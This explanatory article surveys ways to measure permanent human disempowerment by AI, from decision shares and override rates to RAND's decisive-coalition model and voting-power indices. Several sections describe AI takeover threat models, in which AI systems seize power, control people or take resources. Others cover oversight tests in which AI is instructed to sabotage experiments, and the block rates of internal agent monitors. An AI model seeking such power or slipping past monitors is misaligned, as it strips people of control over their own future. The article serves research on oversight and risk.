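# Measuring permanent human disempowerment when there are no mass casualties

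## What it means for people to survive but lose control

Permanent human disempowerment is a possible outcome of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in which people survive, perhaps in large numbers and in comfort, but lose meaningful influence over civilization's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. That influence could pass to AI systems or to operators, the people or organisations that command powerful AI systems. Researchers usually discuss this outcome alongside human extinction and the collapse of civilization. It is harder to measure than either, partly because disasters are most often measured by how many people die.

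If an event kills nobody, its death count is zero, even if elections no longer decide anything and nobody could replace the systems that run the economy. Refining the count does not help much, since years of life lost and years lived in poor health are also zero for a population that stays long-lived and well. A death count can also rank two outcomes in the wrong order. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that large, healthy populations could remain disempowered permanently, whereas the survivors of extraordinary mortality could still have a workable route to recovery.

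### From extinction to lost potential

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described the magnitude of a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability. He divided intensity into two levels, endurable and terminal. People recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm either kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they have little hope of the sort of life they aspire to. For a single person, death is the obvious example, but Bostrom also listed a lifetime prison sentence. An existential risk is global in scope and terminal in intensity, and its outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

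The second half of that definition covers outcomes in which people survive. Bostrom called sudden extinctions "bangs". In his "crunches", human life continues but never reaches the far more advanced stage he called posthumanity. In his "whimpers", an advanced civilization slowly loses the things people value. "Shrieks" are futures that achieve only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Two of his shrieks involve AI. In one, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out its faulty goals. In the other, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and sets up a world government that reflects the group's values.

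*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in. Extinction locks in a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse locks in a world without civilization. The third category is unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Such a dystopia might be wanted by nobody, only by the people who impose it, or even by most of the people living in it.

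All of these definitions depend on judgements about what is valuable. Bostrom conceded that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without first knowing what is desirable, and in his 2012 wording, quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, the potential at stake became a potential for "desirable future development". So a world that AI systems ran very well forever might not be an existential catastrophe, even though the people living in it would have no power over it. By contrast, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) hold in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people who can no longer direct economic resources toward their chosen ends have suffered an enormous loss of potential, even if their quality of life never falls below today's. Measuring control could not settle this disagreement, because it is about what control is worth. It seems better to measure the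 loss of control first and argue about its value afterwards.

### The two conditions

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that permanent disempowerment requires surviving people to have lost meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and to permanently lack realistic means of restoring it. They define influence as a practical ability, exercised through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI activity. This doesn't require anyone to supervise every action or understand every component. Formal authority is not enough, because a parliament can keep its legal powers after its votes have stopped making a difference.

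Several milder situations resemble this one, the most ordinary being delegation. A government that lets an AI system set electricity prices, but can take the job back next year, has given up a task and kept its influence. Dependence goes further, because people may be unable to manage without a system even though they are legally free to replace it. Dependence alone meets neither condition, but it can gradually weaken the second. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*, Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, warned that people lose skills they stop practising, and may then find that no human can repair what has gone wrong.

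A temporary loss of control meets the first condition but not the second. Bostrom made the same distinction when he classed a decade-long Nazi-style Reich as horrible but endurable. Sienicki and Sienicki define civilizational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain global civilization. Permanent disempowerment differs from collapse because it could occur while all these capacities were growing. The two could also coincide, if survivors rebuilt their factories but still had no say in what the factories were used for.

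The second condition is much harder to establish because it concerns the whole future as well as the present. It amounts to lock-in, a state in which an arrangement of power or values can no longer change from within.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could survive but lose control without any AI system trying to seize power. Their premise is that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need humans to function. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. If AI systems do the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and people lose much of their say over what the economy produces. Something similar could happen to governments. In remarks to CBS News, Kulveit compared future states that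 run on AI to today's oil states, which do not rely on most of their citizens for taxes. He thinks states that do not need their citizens are less likely to be democratic.

The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth and may even grow richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks. Labour's share of GDP falls toward zero, while capital ownership, redistribution or a universal basic income keeps households comfortable, and the usual economic statistics look excellent. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that appears rich. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or firms might stop making resource-intensive goods for people with so little to spend.

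Kulveit and colleagues draw the same distinction for culture and for the state. They liken relative cultural disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant and more widely available than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In relative political disempowerment, elections continue and politicians ostensibly decide, but AI systems advise on legislation, write it and implement much of it, until voters and even politicians have little influence over important decisions. Absolute political disempowerment would threaten basic freedoms. Citizens would live under rules they could not understand without an AI system's help, and institutions would treat human input as a source of error and delay and bypass it.

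"Absolute" disempowerment does not mean total disempowerment, and neither "absolute" nor "relative" implies permanence, since a society could spend thirty years in relative disempowerment and then recover. Relative disempowerment is harder to measure. A bad enough case of absolute disempowerment would eventually raise the death count, because people die without food and shelter, and Kulveit and colleagues think that the process could plausibly end in extinction. Relative disempowerment may never raise the death count. It also does not show up in total income, which is why several of the metrics that they propose, such as AI's share of GDP, are shares.

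They argue from incentives and historical parallels, and the long stability of labour's share of income suggests that the displacement they fear had barely begun when they wrote. This matters more for judging how likely the outcome is than for judging how bad it would be.

### Power over people and power to act

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, examined a different route, in which AI systems actively seize power. He assumed for the sake of argument that they would succeed and asked whether humans would then be disempowered. He argued that this does not follow simply from the AI systems' gain in power, because one party's gain is not always another's loss. In his view, assuming otherwise confuses power-over, the ability to get others to do things they would not otherwise do, with power-to, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. People subject to illegitimate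 power-over lose by it, but one party can gain power-to without anyone else losing. For example, a researcher who develops a cure for cancer becomes rich and gains options, and the patients gain options too.

The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. That is a reason to expect them to seek power-to, so human disempowerment does not follow without further premises. Bales set out two ways to supply them:

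- AI systems might seek control over people in order to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This requires capabilities in a middle band, strong enough to overpower people but not so strong that human work has become useless and human resistance harmless. Even inside that band, trade might serve an AI system better than force.
- AI systems might take resources that people need, or remake the world in ways that suit people badly. The danger is greatest if the systems have what Bales called broadly-scoped goals, which extend over long periods and large scales and which more resources always advance.

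He judged the existing arguments for the most extreme premises speculative. However likely those premises are, the analysis implies that AI power and human disempowerment are separate quantities, so a list of what AI systems own or can do does not measure how much people have lost.

Bales also divided the human loss into three forms. Domination means that somebody holds illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization, and it corresponds to the first condition of permanent disempowerment. A rich population with no say in those decisions is disenfranchised but not incapacitated. On one philosophical view, the ability to control people counts as domination even if nobody uses it. Bales concentrated on power that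 is actively used. An unused ability to overrule people would not appear in a record of who decided what.

### Loss to AI systems and loss to operators

Bales defines humanity as disenfranchised only when no human process steers civilization, and he counts a single dictator's whims as a human process. Humanity would therefore not be disenfranchised under his definition if one tyrant controlled civilization with a perfectly obedient army of machines. Bales acknowledges that a group could use AI to disempower all other humans, but he sets that case aside as a different subject.

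The distinction matters little to the billions of people outside such a group. They have lost their influence and, if nobody can dislodge the group, the means of regaining it. Permanent disempowerment should therefore include loss of control to operators, judged from the position of everyone who is not an operator. Loss to operators and loss to AI systems still need separate entries. When operators take control, humans still formally make decisions and own property, so any statistic that adds up all humans won't show the loss. The chances of restoring control may also differ, because human rulers age and quarrel with one another, and AI systems might do neither.

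### Severity, probability and types of scale

Severity is how bad an outcome is if it happens, and probability is how likely it is to happen. Sienicki and Sienicki use a separate quantity for each. *H* runs from 0 to 1 and describes how much effective influence people have at a given time. *Q* = P(no permanent loss of agency | *F*) is the probability that people avoid permanent loss given some hazardous process *F*, so the probability of permanent loss is 1 − *Q*. People with a low *H* and a high *Q* are in a bad period that they will probably get through, while people with a high *H* and a low *Q* still run their own affairs but are probably about to lose control of them for good. Bales's guess that AI will not seek power insatiably bears on the probability of disempowerment, not its severity.

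Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define a catastrophe ex post, by what is actually lost, or ex ante, by how much an event reduces humanity's potential or the expected value of its future. An ex ante definition based on expected value already includes probabilities, so multiplying a severity defined this way by a probability risks counting some of the uncertainty twice.

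The calculations that a severity score supports depend on its type of scale. An ordinal scale fixes only the order of outcomes. An interval scale also fixes the size of the steps, but its zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale has a true zero as well, as a count of deaths does, so 80 million deaths is twice 40 million. Suppose that someone grades three outcomes 1, 2 and 3, from mild to terrible, and compares the middle one for certain with an even chance of either extreme. Both average 2. If the worst outcome is graded 10 instead, the gamble averages 5.5 and looks worse than the certain outcome. If it is graded 2.5, the gamble averages 1.75 and looks better, although the order of the three outcomes has not changed. Weighing severity by probability therefore requires at least an interval scale, and claiming that one outcome is three times as bad as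 another requires a ratio scale. Sienicki and Sienicki state that their range from 0 to 1 gives an orientation and is not a calibrated scale, so an *H* of 0.4 means more influence than 0.2, but not necessarily twice as much.

### Five test cases

The following outcomes are hypothetical, with numbers chosen so that the measures give different results. Each outcome is assumed to have already happened, so its probability is not a factor. A consequential decision is one that materially changes many people's lives or their later options.

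| Case | Consequential decisions | Income or resources | Way back | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI systems make 95%; elections change nothing | Humans receive 5% of the income of an economy 100 times today's | None | 0 |
| B | AI systems make 95%; twelve operators own and command the systems | Everyone else receives 5% of income | Nobody can remove the twelve | 0 |
| C | Humans govern Earth as now | Humans hold 1% of all resources; AI systems hold the rest | None for the other 99% | 0 |
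| D | AI systems make 95% | Humans receive 60% of income | Humans regularly and successfully reverse what they dislike | 0 |
| E | Human institutions break down and then recover | Not specified | Recovery within 20 years | 80 million |

Case A is permanent relative disempowerment, and it meets both conditions. People receive 5% of an economy 100 times the size of today's, which is five times today's total income, so the average person is five times as rich if the population stays the same size. Any measure based on living standards will show a large improvement. Case B has the same 95% figure as Case A, but twelve people control the machines, so it meets both conditions for everyone except those twelve. Case D also has the 95% figure but meets neither condition, because its people have delegated nearly everything but can still take it back.

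Case C adapts an example from Bales, in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization across it. They might leave Earth alone out of some minimal concern for people, or because humans have weapons destructive enough to make an attack not worthwhile. Bales called this disenfranchisement, since humanity has no say in civilization at the largest scale. He acknowledged that some would deny it is disempowerment, since people can still build a flourishing society, and he left the question somewhat open. The answer depends on what "civilization" means. Case C meets both conditions if the word means everything that descends from life on Earth, but neither if it means only life on Earth.

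In case E, about 1% of people now alive die, and permanent disempowerment does not occur. Bostrom's scheme would class it as global but endurable, alongside a conventional world war. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the bar for an existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and relegates violence on a planetary scale to a lesser class. But Bostrom wrote that an endurable risk may be neither acceptable nor minor, so the objection applies more to readers who take "not existential" to mean "not severe". A death count ranks E as by far the worst of the five cases and does not distinguish between the other four. A measure of permanent disempowerment alone gives E a score of zero, the same score the death count gives A.

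## The share of consequential decisions made by AI

Permanent disempowerment is a loss of influence, so one way to measure it is to track who makes decisions. For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, among other indicators, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and how much AI systems spend unsupervised. For the state, they suggest tracking the role of AI systems in legal processes, policy formation and security services. They do not say which corporate decisions are major, or when an AI system has "primarily" made one, and the measured fraction depends heavily on both.

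The decision share is a more general measure. It is the fraction of consequential decisions, weighted by stakes, that AI systems in effect make. An analyst could calculate it for one company, for a government or, in principle, for a whole civilization.

### Calculating a decision share

The calculation has four steps:

1. List the consequential decisions in a domain over some period, such as everything that a country's banks decided last year about loans, branches and mergers.
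2. Give each decision *i* a weight *w*ᵢ for its stakes. One option is the number of people it affects multiplied by how much it changes their lives or their later options.
3. Judge how far AI settled the decision at the time it took effect, on a scale *a*ᵢ that runs from 0 (people decided without AI) to 1 (an AI system decided alone).
4. Multiply each *a*ᵢ by its weight, add up the results and divide by the total weight.

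In symbols, the decision share is

D = Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

The fraction that Kulveit and colleagues propose is the special case in which major decisions have a weight of 1, all other decisions have a weight of 0, and *a*ᵢ is either 0 or 1.

Suppose a bank makes 1,000 decisions in a month. An AI system approves or refuses 990 small loans, and the directors make the other ten decisions, such as whether to close branches or buy a competitor. AI makes 99% of the decisions by count. If each loan decision has a weight of 1 and each of the directors' decisions has a weight of 396, the total weight is 990 + 3,960 = 4,950, and AI's decision share is 990 / 4,950 = 20%.

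The decision share depends mostly on the weights. It would be 71% if each of the directors' decisions had a weight of 40, and 2.4% if each had a weight of 4,000. Watching the bank more closely wouldn't reveal the right weight, because how much a merger matters compared with a loan is partly a moral question. An analyst can publish the share under several sets of weights, and should probably distrust any conclusion that holds under only one of them.

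Analysts can also easily count the same stakes twice. If directors write a lending policy and an AI system applies it, the policy has already determined much of what happens to each applicant. Weighting the policy by all the loans made under it, and then adding a weight for each loan, would exaggerate the total. It is more accurate to weight the policy by the difference it made and each loan by what the policy left open. Control over the options people see needs a different kind of measure, because a board can choose freely from a shortlist that an AI system has already narrowed.

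The values of *a*ᵢ can matter even more than the weights. Suppose the bank's directors start getting an AI recommendation on each of their ten decisions and soon accept the recommendations almost automatically. An analyst might then raise *a*ᵢ for those decisions from 0 to 0.9. This would raise the decision share from 20% to 92%, even though the directors still sign everything they signed before.

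### Nominal and effective control

An organisation's rules show who has the authority to decide. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies that use AI in their own AI research and development (R&D). One is a list of the actions that AI systems may take at each level of human approval, including actions that need none. Such a list describes only nominal control. Under the paper's definition of oversight, overseers must understand the process and exercise informed control over it. An organisation that can do both may still skip them to save time or money.

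The override rate, the fraction of AI recommendations that people reject or change, is the most obvious evidence of effective control, but a low rate is ambiguous. Reviewers in two benefits offices might both overturn 2 of every 100 AI recommendations. In one office, the AI system makes 2 mistakes per 100 cases and the reviewers catch both. In the other, it makes 10 mistakes and the reviewers catch only 2, so they miss most of the mistakes despite having the same override rate. The rate is even harder to interpret if reviewers also overturn some good recommendations.

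Planted errors can help show whether human overseers really judge what an AI system proposes or just rubber-stamp it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, suggests sending overseers examples that they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. Overseers who miss most of these examples are rubber-stamping. Chan and colleagues describe a similar test for a whole organisation. In a sealed-off copy of a company's working environment, testers would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or manipulate results, and would record the percentage of attempts that the company's oversight catches. Another of their metrics compares the defect rate in AI-generated work at different levels of oversight. If work that people have checked closely contains as many defects as similar unchecked work, the checking is probably achieving little.

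One reply to the online post points out that testers tend to plant the kinds of errors they already expect. It adds that oversight can fail even when reviewers spot a problem, because they may keep quiet for fear of liability or the organisation may be slow to act. The test has another limitation as a measure of disempowerment, because a reviewer who is good at catching arithmetic mistakes may still accept every competent recommendation that serves the wrong objective. The planted items would therefore need to include proposals that are technically sound but contrary to what the people in charge want.

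Time limits how much control a reviewer can have. Someone who must approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If each file takes six minutes to read, the reviewer can read at most 80 files, so the AI system has in effect decided the other 320 or more cases, even if a person signed them.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has published figures on its own staff's use of AI. According to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian-language account of a study the company released in October, reading all the output of interactive Claude sessions could take some teams more than half of the working week. Employees said that checking results and coordinating work seriously limited their use of more AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry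 level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that, by August, agents directed by employees were running for six times as many hours as the employees worked. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, compared with 10% the previous autumn. The agents also spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. This waiting suggests that people still controlled whether the work went ahead, but it does not show how carefully they checked the work before approving it.

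Anthropic has also disclosed how often its monitoring systems intervene. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an automated monitor checks every action on the company's most-used internal platform before it takes effect. Of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human.

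Software does the blocking, so these rates don't measure how often humans override the AI. They are also ambiguous, as with the two benefits offices. A block rate of one in 47,000 could mean that the agents almost never do anything dangerous or that the monitor misses much of what they do. Most of the billion "decisions" must also have been tiny. About 30,000 agents were working on the platform at any one time, so if they account for most of the total, each made around a thousand decisions a day. An unweighted count gives each of those steps the same weight as the choice of which model to train.

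Chan and colleagues propose surveying staff each time a high-stakes decision comes up, such as setting research priorities, starting a training run or deploying a model. The survey would ask how AI was involved and how much oversight people exercised over it. Someone would first have to identify the high-stakes decisions, which Chan and colleagues list among the work still to do. Surveys can also mislead. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report that relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used AI, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Chan and colleagues accept that no single metric is enough and recommend reading several together. For example, they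 think it could be a serious concern if AI use for high-stakes decisions and defects in AI-generated work rose at the same time.

### What two existing measurements found

Researchers can study how people hand over their judgement without a complete list of decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Because transcripts seldom show what someone truly values, they mainly graded the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe.

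Of these grades, action distortion potential is the closest to a decision share. It is mild when someone asks Claude whether to send a message now, and severe when someone hands over many decisions across different areas of life. Value judgement distortion potential is severe when someone systematically leaves moral judgements to the model. Reality distortion potential is severe when the model confirms delusions or makes up information. Under this definition, deference alone does not count as disempowerment. A patient who follows a doctor's advice is disempowered only if the advice leads to false beliefs or to choices that conflict with the patient's own values.

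A small Claude model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest. The most common severe grade was for reality distortion potential, at 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were also between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000.

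About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and users seemed to send them with little or no change.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user returning to express regret. They found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actualised action distortion in 0.018%. They regard both figures as likely lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

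Over 95% of the larger model's grades fell within one level of a human rater's grade, but on a four-level scale this counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". When fewer than one conversation in 1,000 is severe, a small tendency to overgrade or undergrade could change the reported rate substantially. The trend is also uncertain. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had submitted feedback, but the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed.

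Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is closer to the formula because it starts from a list of work. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated they were.

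The grades come from a scale by Epoch AI, a research institute. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large pieces of the work under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading", it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At level 5, no human is involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a level 5 system would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

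In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. The share of decisions made by AI depends on the level at which a task counts as decided by AI. It is more than 90% if the cut-off is level 3, 26% if it is level 4, and zero if it is level 5. A cut-off can also exaggerate change. If many tasks were already just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of the work up to level 4.

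AI's share of tasks can also differ from its share of decisions. In its June essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that its engineers still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and that Claude remained much weaker at choosing goals. Choosing goals carries the largest stakes, so AI's stakes-weighted share of decisions in Anthropic's research could be well below 26%.

The index relies on Claude models to assess Claude's contribution, which makes outside evidence valuable. From August to October 2026, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found employees used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a summary by Anthropic co-founder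 Sam McCandlish, who wrote that METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Both findings are compatible with the figure of 26% for tasks led by Claude, but they do not confirm it. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public version of the review.

Neither measurement can give a decision share for society. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, so a finance minister's question about a budget would have the same weight as a teenager's question about a text message. They also studied one company's consumer product, which leaves out AI systems that approve loans or sort job applications without a conversation. They do suggest a link to gradual disempowerment. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if their work departs from human values, important parts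 of the economy and culture could drift from those values too. But Sharma and colleagues describe the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything they measured.

Anthropic's index covers an organisation that builds AI, employs experts in using it and has unusually good access to it. Courts, hospitals and ministries may be far behind in handing decisions to AI, and may hand over quite different kinds. Even if every AI company published the same index, the results would describe only one industry, though that industry matters more than its size suggests because its choices affect what AI systems everywhere can do.

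### When using AI gives people more power

Measures of how much people use AI have a more basic problem. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed metrics do not distinguish empowering uses from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost any power that matters. A programmer who knows what she wants and gets it in an hour instead of a month can do more than before. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between augmenting people's abilities and displacing their influence as an open research question.

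A partial answer is to look at how people use AI as well as how often. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes how Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude use, distinguishes augmentation from automation. In augmentation, users work through a task with Claude, ask for explanations or seek feedback. In automation, they delegate the whole task and exchange few messages. Anthropic classed just over half of Claude.ai conversations as augmentation in January 2026, while automation dominated among businesses that connect their own software to Claude.

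This classification is useful for economists, but it sorts conversations by style, which is a poor indicator of how much power a person gives up. Someone who delegates the layout of a spreadsheet gives up nothing important. But the users who had Claude write their romantic messages exchanged dozens of messages with it, so their conversations would look like collaboration if judged by the number of turns.

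The online post suggests that researchers could supplement usage figures with interviews of people who use AI in a particular job, and test whether people can predict important features of what a system will do. On this view, an artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than someone who keeps prompting an image generator and picks the result they like best. One reply makes a comparison with musical instruments. A piano lets people compose music they could hardly compose with their voice alone. Editing sound waves directly can produce any sound, but it does not help a composer in the same way.

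Another suggestion is to ask people whether they feel disempowered, but their answers may be misleading. In *Who's in Charge?*, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. People may enjoy handing over a decision and regret it later, or they may truly prefer to defer. A survey taken straight after the conversation would not distinguish between the two.

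Planted errors seem more promising because they test whether people reject a system's proposals when they should. They work best when someone can specify the right response in advance, which is easier for a fraudulent invoice than for a national budget.

One could also change the formula so that *a*ᵢ depends only on who chose the aim, not who carried it out. The programmer would then keep full credit for her software. This removes much of the objection, but it can miss consequential choices about methods. For example, a hospital may tell an AI system to allocate beds fairly, and the system's interpretation of "fairly" will determine which patients wait. An analyst would have to list that interpretation as a separate decision, and might not know that it had been made.

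### The test cases

The table applies the decision share to the five test cases, on the assumption that the 95% figures are already weighted by stakes and that AI systems play no larger part in case E than they do today.

| Case | Decision share | Permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Yes |
| B | 95% | Yes, for everyone but the twelve operators |
| C | Today's level, or about 99% | Depends on what "civilization" includes |
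| D | 95% | No |
| E | Today's level | No |

Cases A and D have the same score, although people in D can take back what they have delegated. Their reversals already count as decisions within the 5% that people make. An analyst could try to give reversals more weight by not counting the reversed decisions toward the AI share. But people who like most of what AI systems decide rarely need to overrule them, even if they easily could. If people reversed 3% of the AI systems' decisions, measured by stakes, the share would fall only from 95% to about 92%.

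If the twelve operators in Case B tell the AI systems what to aim for, an analyst who credits each decision to whoever chose its aim could assign nearly all decisions to humans. The AI systems' share would then fall close to zero, even though everyone else would be as powerless as before.

The score for case C depends on the list of decisions in the first step. If the list includes only decisions about life on Earth, the share stays at today's level, because people govern there as they do now. If it also includes everything the AI systems do with their 99% of resources, and stakes are proportional to resources, the share is about 99%. An analyst who weighted decisions only by their effects on living humans would get a low figure even from the longer list, because the AI systems' activities elsewhere might never affect anyone on Earth.

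## Formal measures of who can change an outcome

The decision share is 95% in both case A and case D because it measures who made each decision, not who could have changed it. Two kinds of formal measure cover the ability to change an outcome. Those from voting theory measure which groups can settle a collective choice. Those from information theory and research on artificial agents measure how many different outcomes a person could bring about.

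### The RAND model

Moon and Boudreaux take the voting approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published in April 2026 through RAND, an American research organisation. They observe that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking how people lose the capacity to make collective decisions. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision.

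Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to fix a collective choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member. On a board of five people that votes by majority, any three directors form a minimal coalition. Any four are decisive but not minimal, because the other three would still be decisive if one left. The board has 16 decisive coalitions, of which 10 are minimal.

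Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- The distribution of decisive coalitions shows which groups can settle choices.
- The size of minimal coalitions shows how few members have to agree.
- The composition of minimal coalitions shows how many of those members are humans and how many are AI systems.

They also describe three ways in which AI could reduce human agency. In one of these, human disenfranchisement, fewer people hold decision-making roles. Bales used "disenfranchisement" more broadly, to mean humanity's loss of influence over civilization. If two of the five directors lose their seats and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide. Minimal coalitions shrink from three members to two but are still entirely human.

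AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. If they take over two of the five seats, minimal coalitions still have three members, but nine of the ten possible coalitions of that size include at least one AI system.

An AI system has agenda control when it shapes which options reach the people who decide. For example, all five directors could keep their seats while an AI system picks which three of 200 building sites they consider. Every metric calculated for the directors' vote would stay the same.

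The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Every decisive group must then contain that coalition, so each member of the coalition has a veto, and outsiders cannot change anything even if they all agree. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a society is from this state, which they treat as the point of irreversibility. The coalition could still choose to share its power, so the definition alone does not make the state permanent. Boudreaux doubts that the coalition would do so, for practical rather than mathematical reasons.

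### Arrow's dictator

The end state resembles the dictatorship in a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow studied rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. He required a rule to work for any combination of individual rankings, to rank one option above another whenever everyone does, and to rank any two options only by how individuals rank those two. He proved that, with a finite number of voters, the only rules that meet all these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

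A common proof starts with the coalition of all voters, which is decisive because the rule must respect unanimous preferences. It then shows that any decisive coalition with two or more members contains a smaller decisive coalition. Repeating this step eventually leaves a decisive coalition of one person.

Arrow's dictator is the RAND end state with a coalition of one. The RAND definition also covers twelve operators who must all agree, which social choice theorists call an oligarchy. It even fits a board of five humans that requires unanimity, because its only minimal coalition is the whole board. Besides establishing that only one coalition remains, an analyst therefore needs to know who belongs to it and who is left out.

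The theorem does not predict that societies will drift toward dictatorship. Real institutions avoid a dictator by breaking one of Arrow's conditions. Majority voting, for example, does not always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose that three directors rank sites X, Y and Z as follows:

| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Director 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Director 3 | Z | X | Y |

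In a group, majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No option then beats both of the others, so the winner depends on the voting procedure.

### Voting power on a five-seat board

Counting seats can understate the power of AI systems that vote together. The Penrose-Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose and John Banzhaf devised independently, takes this into account. A member is critical to a coalition if the coalition is decisive with that member and not decisive without them. If *n*ᵢ is the number of coalitions to which member *i* is critical, that member's index is

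βᵢ = *n*ᵢ / Σ *n*ⱼ

where the sum covers all members. On the all-human board, each director is critical to the six coalitions that contain exactly two of the other four. The total is 30, so each director has 6/30, or 20%.

Now suppose that AI systems hold two seats and always vote as one. This bloc needs one more vote for a majority, so it is critical when one or two of the three humans join it. There are three ways to choose one human and three ways to choose two, so the bloc is critical to six coalitions. Each human is critical to two coalitions, one with the AI bloc alone and one with both of the other humans. The total count of critical votes is 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12. The AI bloc has 6/12, or half, of the index, and each human has 2/12, or one sixth.

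If the AI bloc gains a third seat, it wins every vote. Neither of the two remaining humans is then critical to any coalition, so the bloc's share of the index is 100%.

| Board | AI share of seats | AI share of index | Each human's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Two AI seats, voting independently | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Two AI seats, voting as one | 40% | 50% | 16.7% |
| Three AI seats, voting as one | 60% | 100% | 0% |

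The third seat adds 20 percentage points to the AI bloc's share of seats and 50 to its share of power. One step in a series can therefore matter far more than others that look similar. Moon and Boudreaux expect their own metrics to help detect this kind of nonlinear change.

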